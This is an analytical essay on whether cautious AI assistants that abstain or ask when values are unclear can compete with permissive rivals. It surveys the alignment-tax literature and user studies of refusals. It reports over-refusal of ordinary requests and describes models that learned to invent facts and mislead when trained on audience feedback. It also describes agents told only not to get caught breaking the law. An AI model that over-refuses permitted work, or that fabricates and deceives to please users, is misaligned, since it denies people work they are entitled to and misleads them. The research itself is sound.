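# User migration from cautious to permissive AI assistants as evidence on competitiveness

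## What a conservative AI is, and why its competitiveness is doubted

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks. Developers train them to decline some requests, but each developer sets different limits, and a user who meets a refusal from one assistant can open another within a minute. The market therefore provides a record of how people choose between cautious and permissive assistants.

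Today's assistants offer a small and imperfect test of a prediction about far more powerful systems. One proposal for making a superintelligence (an AI well beyond people at almost every intellectual task) less dangerous is to have it hold back wherever it is unclear whether people would want what it is about to do. Some people doubt this proposal because they expect that such a system, even if engineers could build it, would lose to rivals that do not hold back.

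### An example: redesigning a city

Suppose a city government asks a very capable AI to redesign its institutions, from the permit offices up to the council. Much of the work involves kinds of arrangements that people have lived under and have approved or rejected many times. For example, the AI merges two licensing departments that ask applicants for the same papers, schedules the budget's publication a month earlier so that residents can read it before the vote, and copies a complaints procedure that has worked in other towns.

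The search then turns up the option of abolishing council elections and instead using a statistical model of how each resident would vote on each question, given the time to study it. The system forecasts that this option would score best on every measure the city supplied. But nobody has lived under such an arrangement or settled whether a predicted vote is worth as much as a cast one. So the system either leaves the option out of the plan or describes it to the city government and waits for an answer.

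A conservative AI abstains or asks when an action is both novel and of unclear value to people. The word has nothing to do with politics. A new alloy for water pipes is novel, but people know what they want from a water pipe, so a conservative AI could go ahead once the alloy tested well. Closing a branch library is contested but not novel, and the city already has procedures for deciding it.

### Where the idea comes from

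Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described the underlying idea by early 2016 in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Conservative learning looks for a rule that is still simple but counts as few things as possible as positive. In his example, someone says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which are not much like the approved numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits equally well and includes only nine numbers, and "primes between 3 and 19" includes seven. A list of just the four approved numbers would be the most cautious rule, but it would never permit anything new.

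The choice of rule matters because a powerful system searches a wide range of options and picks an extreme one. Yudkowsky's standard example is an early proposal to teach an AI what good outcomes are by showing it smiling faces. The simplest concept that separates smiles from other things might be best satisfied by enormous numbers of molecule-sized smiley faces. A conservative concept would require smiles on the faces of real people who feel pleasure. That is closer to what was intended but still not good, since, as Yudkowsky notes, such a system might produce the smiles with heroin, a drug that already exists.

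He also describes a "burrito problem", which shows how conservatism saves developers work. Developers show a system five burritos and five other things, then ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. They could try to rule out poison by adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but the system might then learn nothing about ricin. Conservatism relies on the good examples instead. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a burrito that closely resembles them in all respects is probably not poisonous either. The city's designers likewise could not list in advance every way a constitution might go wrong.

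The same restraint can apply to means as well as ends. A conservative system planning to make a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how people make burritos, even if it could build a nanomachine to assemble one. If the nanomachine were much better on other grounds, the system could flag that step and ask the user to check it. These two designs correspond to abstaining and asking, the two halves of the definition.

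Yudkowsky offers conservatism as one of several components of a safe system. A strong enough search might find a dangerous case that still falls inside the conservative boundary, and a user who checks a flagged step can be wrong about it. Commenting on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano preferred a system that keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches are equivalent. The difference matters little here, because either system would avoid strange objects that might not be what people meant.

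### The competitiveness objection

A system's competitiveness is its ability to keep users, money and influence against rivals built without its restraints. The competitiveness objection is that less cautious AIs would displace a conservative AI, so its safety would not matter. For example, a neighbouring city might have a system with no such restraint, which goes straight to predicted votes and settles in a day what takes the first city half a year. If firms and residents move there, the first city's caution protects fewer and fewer people, and most people live under predicted votes even if these turn out to be a terrible idea.

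*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (what it takes to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist). A conservative AI could fall behind on all three. It passes over options that might have scored best, it takes up the time of the people it consults, and its developers may need extra months to teach it what counts as unclear. These losses make up the alignment tax, which is what a developer or user gives up by choosing the safer system.

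Kokotajlo applies the distinction to a general worry that at least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that aligned AIs will not. He points out that the advantage may be small, in which case it would lead to victory only if competition on cost and performance were extremely intense. The size of the handicap also depends a good deal on the type of competition. Kokotajlo considers AIs designed to avoid having a large impact on the world, which are similar to conservative AIs. He suspects that they would do badly as advisers to world leaders locked in a power struggle, where advice must have large effects to be useful, but well enough in an economy that AI takes over gradually.

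### The argument from the market

The objection is a prediction, and the present market is one place to look for support. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Users leave cautious assistants for permissive ones.
2. Developers follow users, and make their systems less cautious in order to keep them.
3. The same forces will act on superintelligent systems.
4. Therefore conservative systems will lose.

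The first two premises describe a selection pressure, meaning that choices by users, buyers or developers systematically tend to make one kind of system more common. The third is that this pressure will continue. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several authors defend parts of it, usually while writing about something else, and none should be assumed to endorse all of it.

The most direct work on the first premise is *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025). It uses data from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. From these choices, Kireyev and Vitorino estimated how people decide whether to make risky requests and which model to use, given that it may refuse. They found that strict moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for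 the risky prompts, as the premise predicts. But the proprietary models had larger market shares despite refusing more often, because their answers were better. Picking an answer on a comparison site is also very different from cancelling a subscription.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* comes closest to making the whole market argument. The essay considers proposals to keep AI as a tool that only informs people, who then approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that users want tasks done rather than advice about them, and that free markets and military competition will penalise systems that cannot act for themselves. Part of the argument is about speed. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, and if review takes a tenth, the limit is a factor of ten. As the AI's share of the time shrinks, human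 review becomes the bottleneck and removing it becomes more tempting. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift, but expects the pressure to persist. These arguments are about AIs that must wait for approval, and they hardly address refusals.

Evidence for the second premise is plentiful but mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a potentially catastrophic model. It also reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that the department then cut its use of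 Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. In these cases developers were responding to rivals and to a government customer. Consumers, as far as they reacted, moved toward Claude, which climbed to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated customers, voters and readers, then trained the models on the feedback. Sales, vote shares and engagement rose, but the models also produced more misleading product claims, inflammatory rhetoric and invented facts without being asked to. One post about a news article, for example, inflated the death count. The experiment makes it plausible that a developer could lose a safety property just by training a model on what its users prefer, although the property lost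 here was honesty and the audiences were simulated.

The main source for the third premise is Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks tells a story, which he labels speculative, in which companies give their AI agents goals along with side-constraints. Most companies write "don't break the law", but a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has all the first agent's options and more, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. The reasoning readily applies to a conservative AI, since a system that will not take unjudged options also chooses from a smaller set. But it assumes that the extra options are worth having. An agent can do worse with more options if it misjudges them, or if customers and courts punish it for using them.

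In a growth model from the research organisation RAND, economic growth from 2025 to 2045 averages 3.8 percentage points a year higher in a world that embraces autonomous agents than in one that keeps AI strictly assistive. However, the agent scenario assumes that safety and alignment, the problems a conservative AI is meant to address, have already been solved.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. A conservative AI could lose some users and still keep most of them, while the competitiveness objection requires that it be displaced. There is also disagreement about how competitive a safe system needs to be. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines a solution in a way that does not require keeping up with extremely incautious actors, and wants to leave open the option of giving up some of the benefits of AI for the sake of safety.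 On that view, a conservative AI that falls behind reckless rivals has not failed at its task, although somebody still has to deal with those rivals.

### Four kinds of caution

People call an assistant cautious for at least four reasons, and the evidence often doesn't distinguish between them. The city's AI can give people all of these reasons in one morning.

A conservative AI is defined by abstaining when values are unclear, which differs from three other kinds of caution. When a resident asks the system how to forge a parking permit, it could answer, but it refuses because its developer has already decided that such help would be bad and forbids it by policy. When an official asks how many people will ride a proposed tram line in 2060, it abstains because it lacks the knowledge to give a reliable figure. Later, it has prepared 4,000 letters ending the leases on city garages. It can send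 them, and cities send such letters all the time, but it asks before acting because a mistake would be hard to undo. Finally, it comes to the plan for predicted votes. It could carry out the plan competently and no policy mentions it, but it abstains because values are unclear.

The reasons matter because a less cautious rival offers something different in each case. The would-be forger gets what he wanted. The official gets a number for 2060 that may be worthless, and may not find out for decades. The rival saves an hour on the letters, at some risk of a large mistake. In the case of the votes, it delivers a new form of government whose value nobody knows. Someone might readily switch assistants for one of these and never for another.

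The common terms don't clearly separate an assistant's reasons for declining a request. A refusal is a reply in which an assistant declines a request, whether for policy reasons or for lack of knowledge, so a log of refusals can mix the two. Abstention means not answering or not acting because the system is unsure, whether about facts or values. Over-refusal is refusal of a request that the developer's own policy would allow, as when an assistant mistakes a question about killing a frozen computer program for one about violence. A user who leaves after an over-refusal is leaving because of an error, which the developer can correct without relaxing its policy.

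An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and alter. ADL, the American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, stresses how easily users can customise such models. A developer can train one to refuse requests, but cannot stop a user from training the refusals away. Multi-homing means using several competing services at the same time. For example, a novelist may keep one assistant for contracts and letters and another for murder scenes. In the second company's figures she looks like a user who has switched, although she is still the first company's customer and only takes a few requests elsewhere.

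Nearly all the available data concern refusals under a content policy. These refusals happen many times a day and leave a recognisable sentence in the log, and developers announce changes to the rules. Data on abstaining for lack of knowledge and on asking before acting are much scarcer. There are almost no data on abstaining because values are unclear, since no company sells an assistant designed to do this.

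## How competition could select against caution, or for it

The competitiveness objection is convincing only if there is reason to expect that a cautious assistant will keep losing users until it has almost none. Alignment researchers and economists have several theories of how competition acts on caution, which differ mostly on how much of a disadvantage caution is and who suffers when it is missing.

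### The alignment tax

The simplest theory is that a developer who pays for safety has less to spend on everything else, so a developer who doesn't pay can sell a better or cheaper product and take the customers. The extra cost of safety is called the alignment tax, and markovial and Dakara describe its two extremes. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system would be useless, and people could only choose between an unaligned AI and none. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano sees two ways to handle the cases in between: get developers to pay the tax, by persuasion or agreement, or find methods that lower it.

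In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner. He notes that NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. Some of the delays he lists, such as human review of every major step, would apply directly to a conservative AI.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, proposed a way to put a number on lost performance, which *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* summarises. If the safer system needs 30% more computing power at the time of use to match the original, the tax is 30%. A system that always has to write two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. One that has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks pays 30%. (Leike put this at 40%, and a reader corrected the sum.)

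Researchers have measured a tax of this kind in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason made it less safe. Further training on safety examples restored the safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. A dataset of direct refusals restored more safety than an alternative dataset but lowered accuracy more. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as J₀ − J₁, or zero if that is negative, where J₀ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J₁ is its performance afterwards.

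Part of this loss seems to come from a flaw in the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of the loss to safety examples that came from other models or from people and did not resemble the model's own writing. Rewriting the examples to fit the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary training, and the models stayed about as safe. But better training data could not remove the disadvantage of giving up options such as predicted votes.

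How much developers spend on safety also depends on how close their rivals are. In the formal model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines their competitive position. A developer with an overwhelming lead spends more on safety than evenly matched rivals do. A small lead can be especially dangerous, because developers just behind may give up safety to catch up.

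Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. Paired participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. But they were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and when they had fallen behind. Those two results come from exploratory analyses, and the effect of falling behind was significant in only some of them. If developers behave like these players, they could become less cautious in response to each other even before any users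 switch assistants.

### Constraints that customers want

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks people apply the tax argument too freely. Constraining one capability may make a product worth buying. A language model fresh from its initial training can produce an enormous range of text, but it is nearly useless for most paid work. Further training greatly narrows that range, and a much larger proportion of what remains is useful. Developers also give up almost nothing by leaving out capabilities that nobody today would pay extra for, such as planning billions of years ahead. Like Kokotajlo, Millidge thinks a small tax is fatal only under very intense competition. He expected the race between Google and OpenAI to settle into a slow oligopoly, but so far it has not.

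This reply covers only some of what a conservative AI would decline to do. The city did ask for the plan that scored best, so there was demand for predicted votes.

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Cameron Berg and co-authors argue that alignment can make a system more capable, which is what they mean by a negative tax. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. It made models less toxic and much more useful, and all the major developers adopted it, including some that the authors think hardly care about alignment. They quote a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that its alignment training improved large models, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

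One commenter objected to the comparison. The commenter very much doubted that capabilities would fall if the people judging the answers had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, and thought they would probably improve, since users often complain about refusals. The training as a whole may therefore make a model more useful while the refusals still make it less so. The objection seems right as far as competition goes, because a cautious assistant competes with an assistant that had all the same training except for the refusals, not with a raw model that nobody would buy.

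Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that tests other models in realistic conversations, trying to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model then scores the results. Misalignment by this measure fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Rinehart names xAI as an exception and says the trend might not hold for much more capable models.

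The scores show that alignment can improve during intense competition, but not that competition caused the improvement, and xAI faced the same competition. The scores also don't measure conservatism, since an assistant that never deceives its user might still carry out a novel plan without asking whether anyone wants it.

Even good methods will probably leave some trade-off between safety and capability. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares it to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end, and argues that such dials are inevitable. More testing takes staff and computing power away from the next model, and access to money and the internet makes a system both more useful and more dangerous. Another of his examples is how strictly a system follows laws and customs, since a stricter system passes up some actions that would have been very good.

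Byrnes expects some people to choose more capable but less safe settings because they are ambitious, competitive or desperate. He doesn't think this is a reason to reject every proposal that lets people trade safety for capability. He would reject one if the safe system could never do what an unsafe one can, even with extra time and money, and was also too weak to do superhuman safety research. Otherwise, he thinks the smaller the penalty for safety the better, because more people will accept a penalty of 0.1% than one of 80%. He also counts on developers wanting to keep their systems under control, and on some kind of enforcement.

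### Who pays for an accident

Competition can favour safety if accidents hurt the firm that sells the service. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms, such as travel agencies, that rent a chatbot from one provider. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore pays for extra safety training, partly to gain an advantage over the others, and together they spend more than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit.

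Much of this follows from Tsoy's assumptions. In the model, the agencies bear the losses from accidents, and extra safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. In reality, many harms fall on other people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. The person who made the image may be a satisfied customer, and the victim can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription they don't have.

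*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who adapt to each other. Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its system, safety costs it 2, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 1. If users never check, a safe developer earns 10 − 2 = 8 per round and an unsafe one earns 10 − 1 = 9, so unsafe systems spread. But if users check every round and leave after the first bad round, an unsafe developer earns 9 only once. Over 20 rounds, it averages 9/20 = 0.45 per round, while the safe developer still earns 8.

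But checking takes effort, and users who trust a system have little reason to keep doing it. Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that almost everyone adopts, and safe systems that almost everyone adopts. The last outcome requires penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

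Users may also gain from having several flawed providers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a user can do as well with many differently misaligned AIs as with one that is perfectly aligned. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, a user who wants moderate caution might combine advice from an overly cautious assistant and an overly permissive one. If competition has already removed the overly cautious assistant, no mixture of the remaining ones will come close to what that user wants.

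Governments can require caution of all competitors, but outside pressure does not always produce the most useful kind. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a developer trying to satisfy regulators, staff or the public will choose measures that do so, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most for the money. Such pressure might do little to encourage abstaining when values are unclear, because a regulator can count refusals to explain bomb-making more easily than it can check whether a system recognised a new moral question.

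### Expensive caution for a few actions

In the usual tax argument, safety adds to the cost of everything a system does. Another proposal is to reserve expensive precautions for the small fraction of actions that could lead to a catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much and the rest cost the same, the total rises by only about 10%. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. But the fraction has to be very small, because the total nearly doubles if 1% of actions cost 100 times as much.

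A conservative AI suits this approach because familiar work, such as merging the licensing departments, would go ahead at full speed. But avoiding even a few actions can lose much of a plan's value. If predicted votes were worth more to the city than the rest of the plan, abstaining on that one item would lose most of the benefit. Someone also has to recognise the few dangerous actions beforehand, which is probably hardest when they are novel.

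The safety tax, or the spending on safety that a technology needs, may also change as AI improves. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) examines how this tax varies with a technology's capability. Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Builders can keep using fire-resistant materials in larger buildings, for example, so the tax shrinks as the technology grows. Computer security needs continual work because new systems bring new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for most technologies to peak while people are still working out how to make them safe, then settle at a steady long-run level. A high or sudden peak makes it hard for developers to coordinate on paying the tax. The long-run level matters because competition has had time to take effect by then.

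In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax will peak with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. Early human-level AI has few ways to threaten humanity's existence, and by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers will probably have found more efficient safety methods. In between, AI may have automated research on capabilities but not on safety, where success is harder to measure. If this is right, a cautious service could do well today and still lose most of its users during the peak, and it would then matter whether they could come back.

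### A model of two services

Suppose a cautious and a permissive service each start with half the users. Every month, 1% of the cautious service's users move to the permissive one, and nobody moves back. After t months the cautious service's share is 0.5 × 0.99^t, which is 44% after a year and 27% after five, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Now suppose 0.25% of the permissive service's users move back each month. If c is the cautious service's share of users, next month's share is c − 0.01c + 0.0025(1 − c). The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, so 0.01c = 0.0025(1 − c), which gives c = 20%.

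| Time | Cautious share, nobody returns | Cautious share, 0.25% return each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 46% |
| 5 years | 27% | 34% |
| 10 years | 15% | 27% |
| 20 years | 4% | 21% |
| Long run | 0% | 20% |

In this model, any steady return flow, however small, leaves the cautious service with a lasting niche instead of extinction. As the cautious service shrinks, it has fewer users left to lose. The permissive service grows, so the 0.25% of its users who return become a larger number of people. The flows balance when the cautious service has a 20% share, because it then loses 1% of 20% and gains 0.25% of 80%, both of which are 0.2% of all users. The ratio of the two rates determines the final share, so if both were four times as high, the share would still settle at 20%, only sooner.

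After one year, market share in the two cases differs by less than two percentage points, so short-term market share is weak evidence of whether a cautious service is shrinking toward zero or settling into a niche. It would be more useful to count users who return, perhaps after a permissive assistant has deleted their files, and new users who choose the cautious service first, since both groups offset the users it loses.

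The rates in this example are made up, and real ones would change over time. Some users may never want anything that the cautious service refuses. If 60% of its original users are like this, its share stops falling at 30% even if nobody returns. But AI developers have large fixed costs. If the cautious service needs a quarter of the market to pay for its next model, it can't stay at 20%, because its answers will get worse and more people will leave. The developer could also keep its users by making its assistant permissive, but then the cautious assistant would no longer exist.

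### What each theory predicts

These theories make different predictions about what should happen in the market:

| Theory | Market shares | Policy changes | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution is a tax | Cautious services keep losing share to equally able rivals, and few users return | Developers loosen their rules after losing users and seldom tighten them again | Mostly third parties, so users have little reason to return |
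| Caution improves the product | Cautious services gain share at equal ability and price | Developers copy the restraint without any law, even if they care little about safety | Users themselves, soon enough to notice |
| Expensive caution covers only a few actions | Shares hardly change, except for a few kinds of task | Developers loosen rules for ordinary requests while tightening them for the most dangerous | Possibly anyone, in rare but very large accidents |
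| Users move in both directions | The cautious share falls, then levels off above zero | Developers diverge, and some keep strict rules for customers who want them | Some users much more than others |
| Outsiders enforce caution | Shares change little among services under the same rules, but users may leave for services beyond their reach | Developers tighten after lawsuits, fines or scandals, even if no users have left | Third parties who can sue or put pressure on governments |

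More than one of these theories could be true, for different kinds of caution, and some observations fit several of them. A cautious assistant may have a large market share because its answers are better, as Kireyev and Vitorino found for proprietary models, so a fair comparison needs assistants of similar ability. A fall in refusals is also ambiguous. If the developer now allows requests that it still considers dangerous, the fall supports the view that caution is a tax. If the developer has only corrected over-refusals and kept its strictest limits, the fall fits better with caution reserved for a few actions.

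## How users react when an assistant refuses

All of these theories depend on how much people mind when an assistant declines a request. Researchers have mostly studied this one reply at a time. Some studies asked people to rate refusals, some let them choose between a refusal and an answer, and one checked chat logs to see whether people kept writing afterwards. Ratings are the easiest to collect, but they are the weakest evidence about competition, since a person can dislike a reply and still keep using the same app.

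### Wrong answers and no answers

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer an assistant that admits it doesn't know something or one that makes up an answer. In the experiment, 599 adults in the United States each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. After each question, they watched an answer the researchers had prepared in advance appear on the screen as if an AI were typing it. Some answers were correct, some were fabricated, and some were refusals that read only "I'm unable to answer that question."

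Participants were divided into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. In each pair, one group was also told that the AI refused because it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

These refusals resemble a conservative AI's abstention more than most refusals researchers have studied, because no policy forbade an answer. However, they still concern facts, such as the forecast of tram passengers in 2060, rather than whether people would want something.

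Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with fabricated ones, and least with refusals. They preferred fabricated answers to refusals even though they rated the fabrications about 0.8 points less accurate than correct answers on a five-point scale. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, the group without refusals averaged 3.38, which works out to roughly 3.8 for a correct answer and 3.0 for a fabricated one. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2.

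Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. Among people who met two refusals, it raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Among people who met four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. If an assistant refuses often, explaining why probably won't stop users from being annoyed.

At the end of the session, participants rated how likable, competent, trustworthy and useful the AI was, and whether they intended to use it in future. Unlike the ratings of individual replies, these ratings of the whole system showed no significant difference between the five groups, Nahar and colleagues found. They matter more for competitiveness than annoyance at a single reply, because people choose assistants rather than individual replies. But each participant used only one system, and someone who had tried two side by side might have noticed which one refused.

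The one exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who agreed with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling fabrications from correct answers, so the customers most likely to prefer an assistant that guesses may be the ones it misleads most.

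Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals did not make the remaining answers more believable, but the design gave participants no reason to trust those answers more. Refusals replaced correct and fabricated answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were wrong whether a participant saw no refusals (nine correct and nine fabricated answers) or four (seven of each). An assistant that refuses mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust. The participants also had nothing at stake if they believed a fabrication.

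Such preferences could change assistants even if no users leave. Nahar and colleagues warn that if people prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, training on human feedback rewards guessing. El and Zou's models similarly became less truthful when trained on the reactions of simulated audiences.

### How the assistant words its refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals on safety grounds. Each of 480 participants put questions to four chatbots while playing someone with either a harmless or a malicious motive. One question was how to make fire without matches, asked by either a camper or a criminal who wanted to burn evidence. Participants then rated the replies on seven-point scales. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

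| Reply | What the assistant does | Satisfaction | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Answers completely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | Gives general information and never mentions that it is holding back | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | Declines in a few words | 2.1 | 2.5 |

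A partial answer lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The motive participants were acting out made very little difference by itself. But all the questions sounded innocent, and the researchers made sure that even the full answers contained nothing harmful. Refusing to explain how to light a campfire looks like an over-refusal whoever is asking. The drops in satisfaction are therefore probably larger than they would be for refusals of plainly dangerous requests.

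A drawback of partial answers is that they please people partly by hiding what is missing. Suppose the city's AI left predicted votes out of its plan and filled the space with general remarks on civic participation. The officials might be happier than if it had told them about the option, but they would never get to decide on it. A conservative AI that abstains could work like this, though it would be somewhat less honest. An AI that asks could not, because it has to describe the option it is asking about.

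Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that the models used partial answers, which users preferred, less often than other styles of refusal. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers last. These findings count slightly against the premise that developers follow users' tastes, at least for the wording of refusals.

More recent models word their refusals differently, but they still rarely give partial answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, several of them released in 2026. The models complied in part with 4% of the requests and declined 77%. When they declined, they gave an ethical reason 70% of the time and no reason 23% of the time, and they seldom mentioned their developer's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their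 refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Refusals included a substantive alternative, such as safer information on the same subject, 39% of the time.

Li and colleagues suspect that moral disapproval may shame or provoke users, but they studied only what the models wrote and did not test this. They also found no refusals that contained a hedge, meaning a phrase that makes a statement less certain. A conservative AI's abstention would consist mostly of hedges, and users have had little chance to react to that kind of response.

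### Choosing between a refusal and an answer

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used almost 50,000 votes comparing pairs of replies on Chatbot Arena, a site later renamed LMArena. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that separated ethical refusals, such as declining to write something hateful, from technical ones, such as saying that the model can't look up today's prices.

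Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, which is below half partly because voters can also declare a tie. Technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%. Pasch also found that ethical refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked.

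The 4% figure is fairly solid because both models received the same prompt, so an unusual prompt can't explain it. The difference between ethical and technical refusals is harder to interpret because the two usually follow different kinds of requests. Still, it is mildly good news for a conservative AI if users are more forgiving of "I don't know" than of "you shouldn't".

These votes show the easiest case of multi-homing, because the second assistant's answer is already on the screen and choosing it takes no effort. Almost everyone chooses it. This is about as much support as data on single replies can give the first premise of the market argument. But someone who takes a refused request to another assistant may well bring the next ten requests back to the first one.

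Kireyev and Vitorino also used votes on the same site to estimate what would happen if all models had to follow the same moderation rules. Their estimates suggest that the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary models, because the weaker open-source ones would lose their advantage on risky prompts.

### Whether users write again

Outside comparison sites, a user normally sees one reply and then either sends another message, which is called re-engagement, or doesn't. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of 354,127 conversations with 15 models to estimate how much a refusal reduces re-engagement.

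Comparing users who met a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading, because they are different people with different requests. For example, someone who types a single outrageous prompt for fun may leave whatever the reply is. A company could measure the effect of refusals by having its assistant refuse at random, but it would then have to answer risky requests that its policy forbids.

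Kireyev instead relied on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In ten of the logged conversations, for example, the user opened with an identical request to one version of GPT-4 for an episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Because the request was the same each time, refusals occurred almost at random, which creates a natural experiment in what users do after a refusal.

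Current models still treat nearly identical prompts differently, though not always by chance. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. It reports that on one task Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. This sensitivity is a problem for Kireyev's method. If small differences in wording decide which prompts a model refuses, and people who word things differently also differ in how likely they are to continue, then refusals aren't random with respect to whether people continue.

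The simpler of the two main ways to keep the prompts comparable was matching. For each prompt the model refused, Kireyev looked for a nearly identical prompt the same model had answered, and compared how often the two sets of users wrote again. Matching is easy to follow, but it discards every conversation without a close match.

The main results come from a doubly robust estimate, which uses all the conversations. It combines two predictions made from the text of the prompt and a score for how risky it is:

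1. how likely the user would be to write again if the model answered
2. how likely the model is to refuse.

The method compares the first prediction with what each refused user did. It then checks that prediction against users who got an answer, giving more weight to those whose prompts the model was more likely to refuse. In a large sample, the result is approximately right if either prediction is accurate, so statisticians call the method doubly robust. But it can be wrong if the data omit something that affects both refusals and re-engagement.

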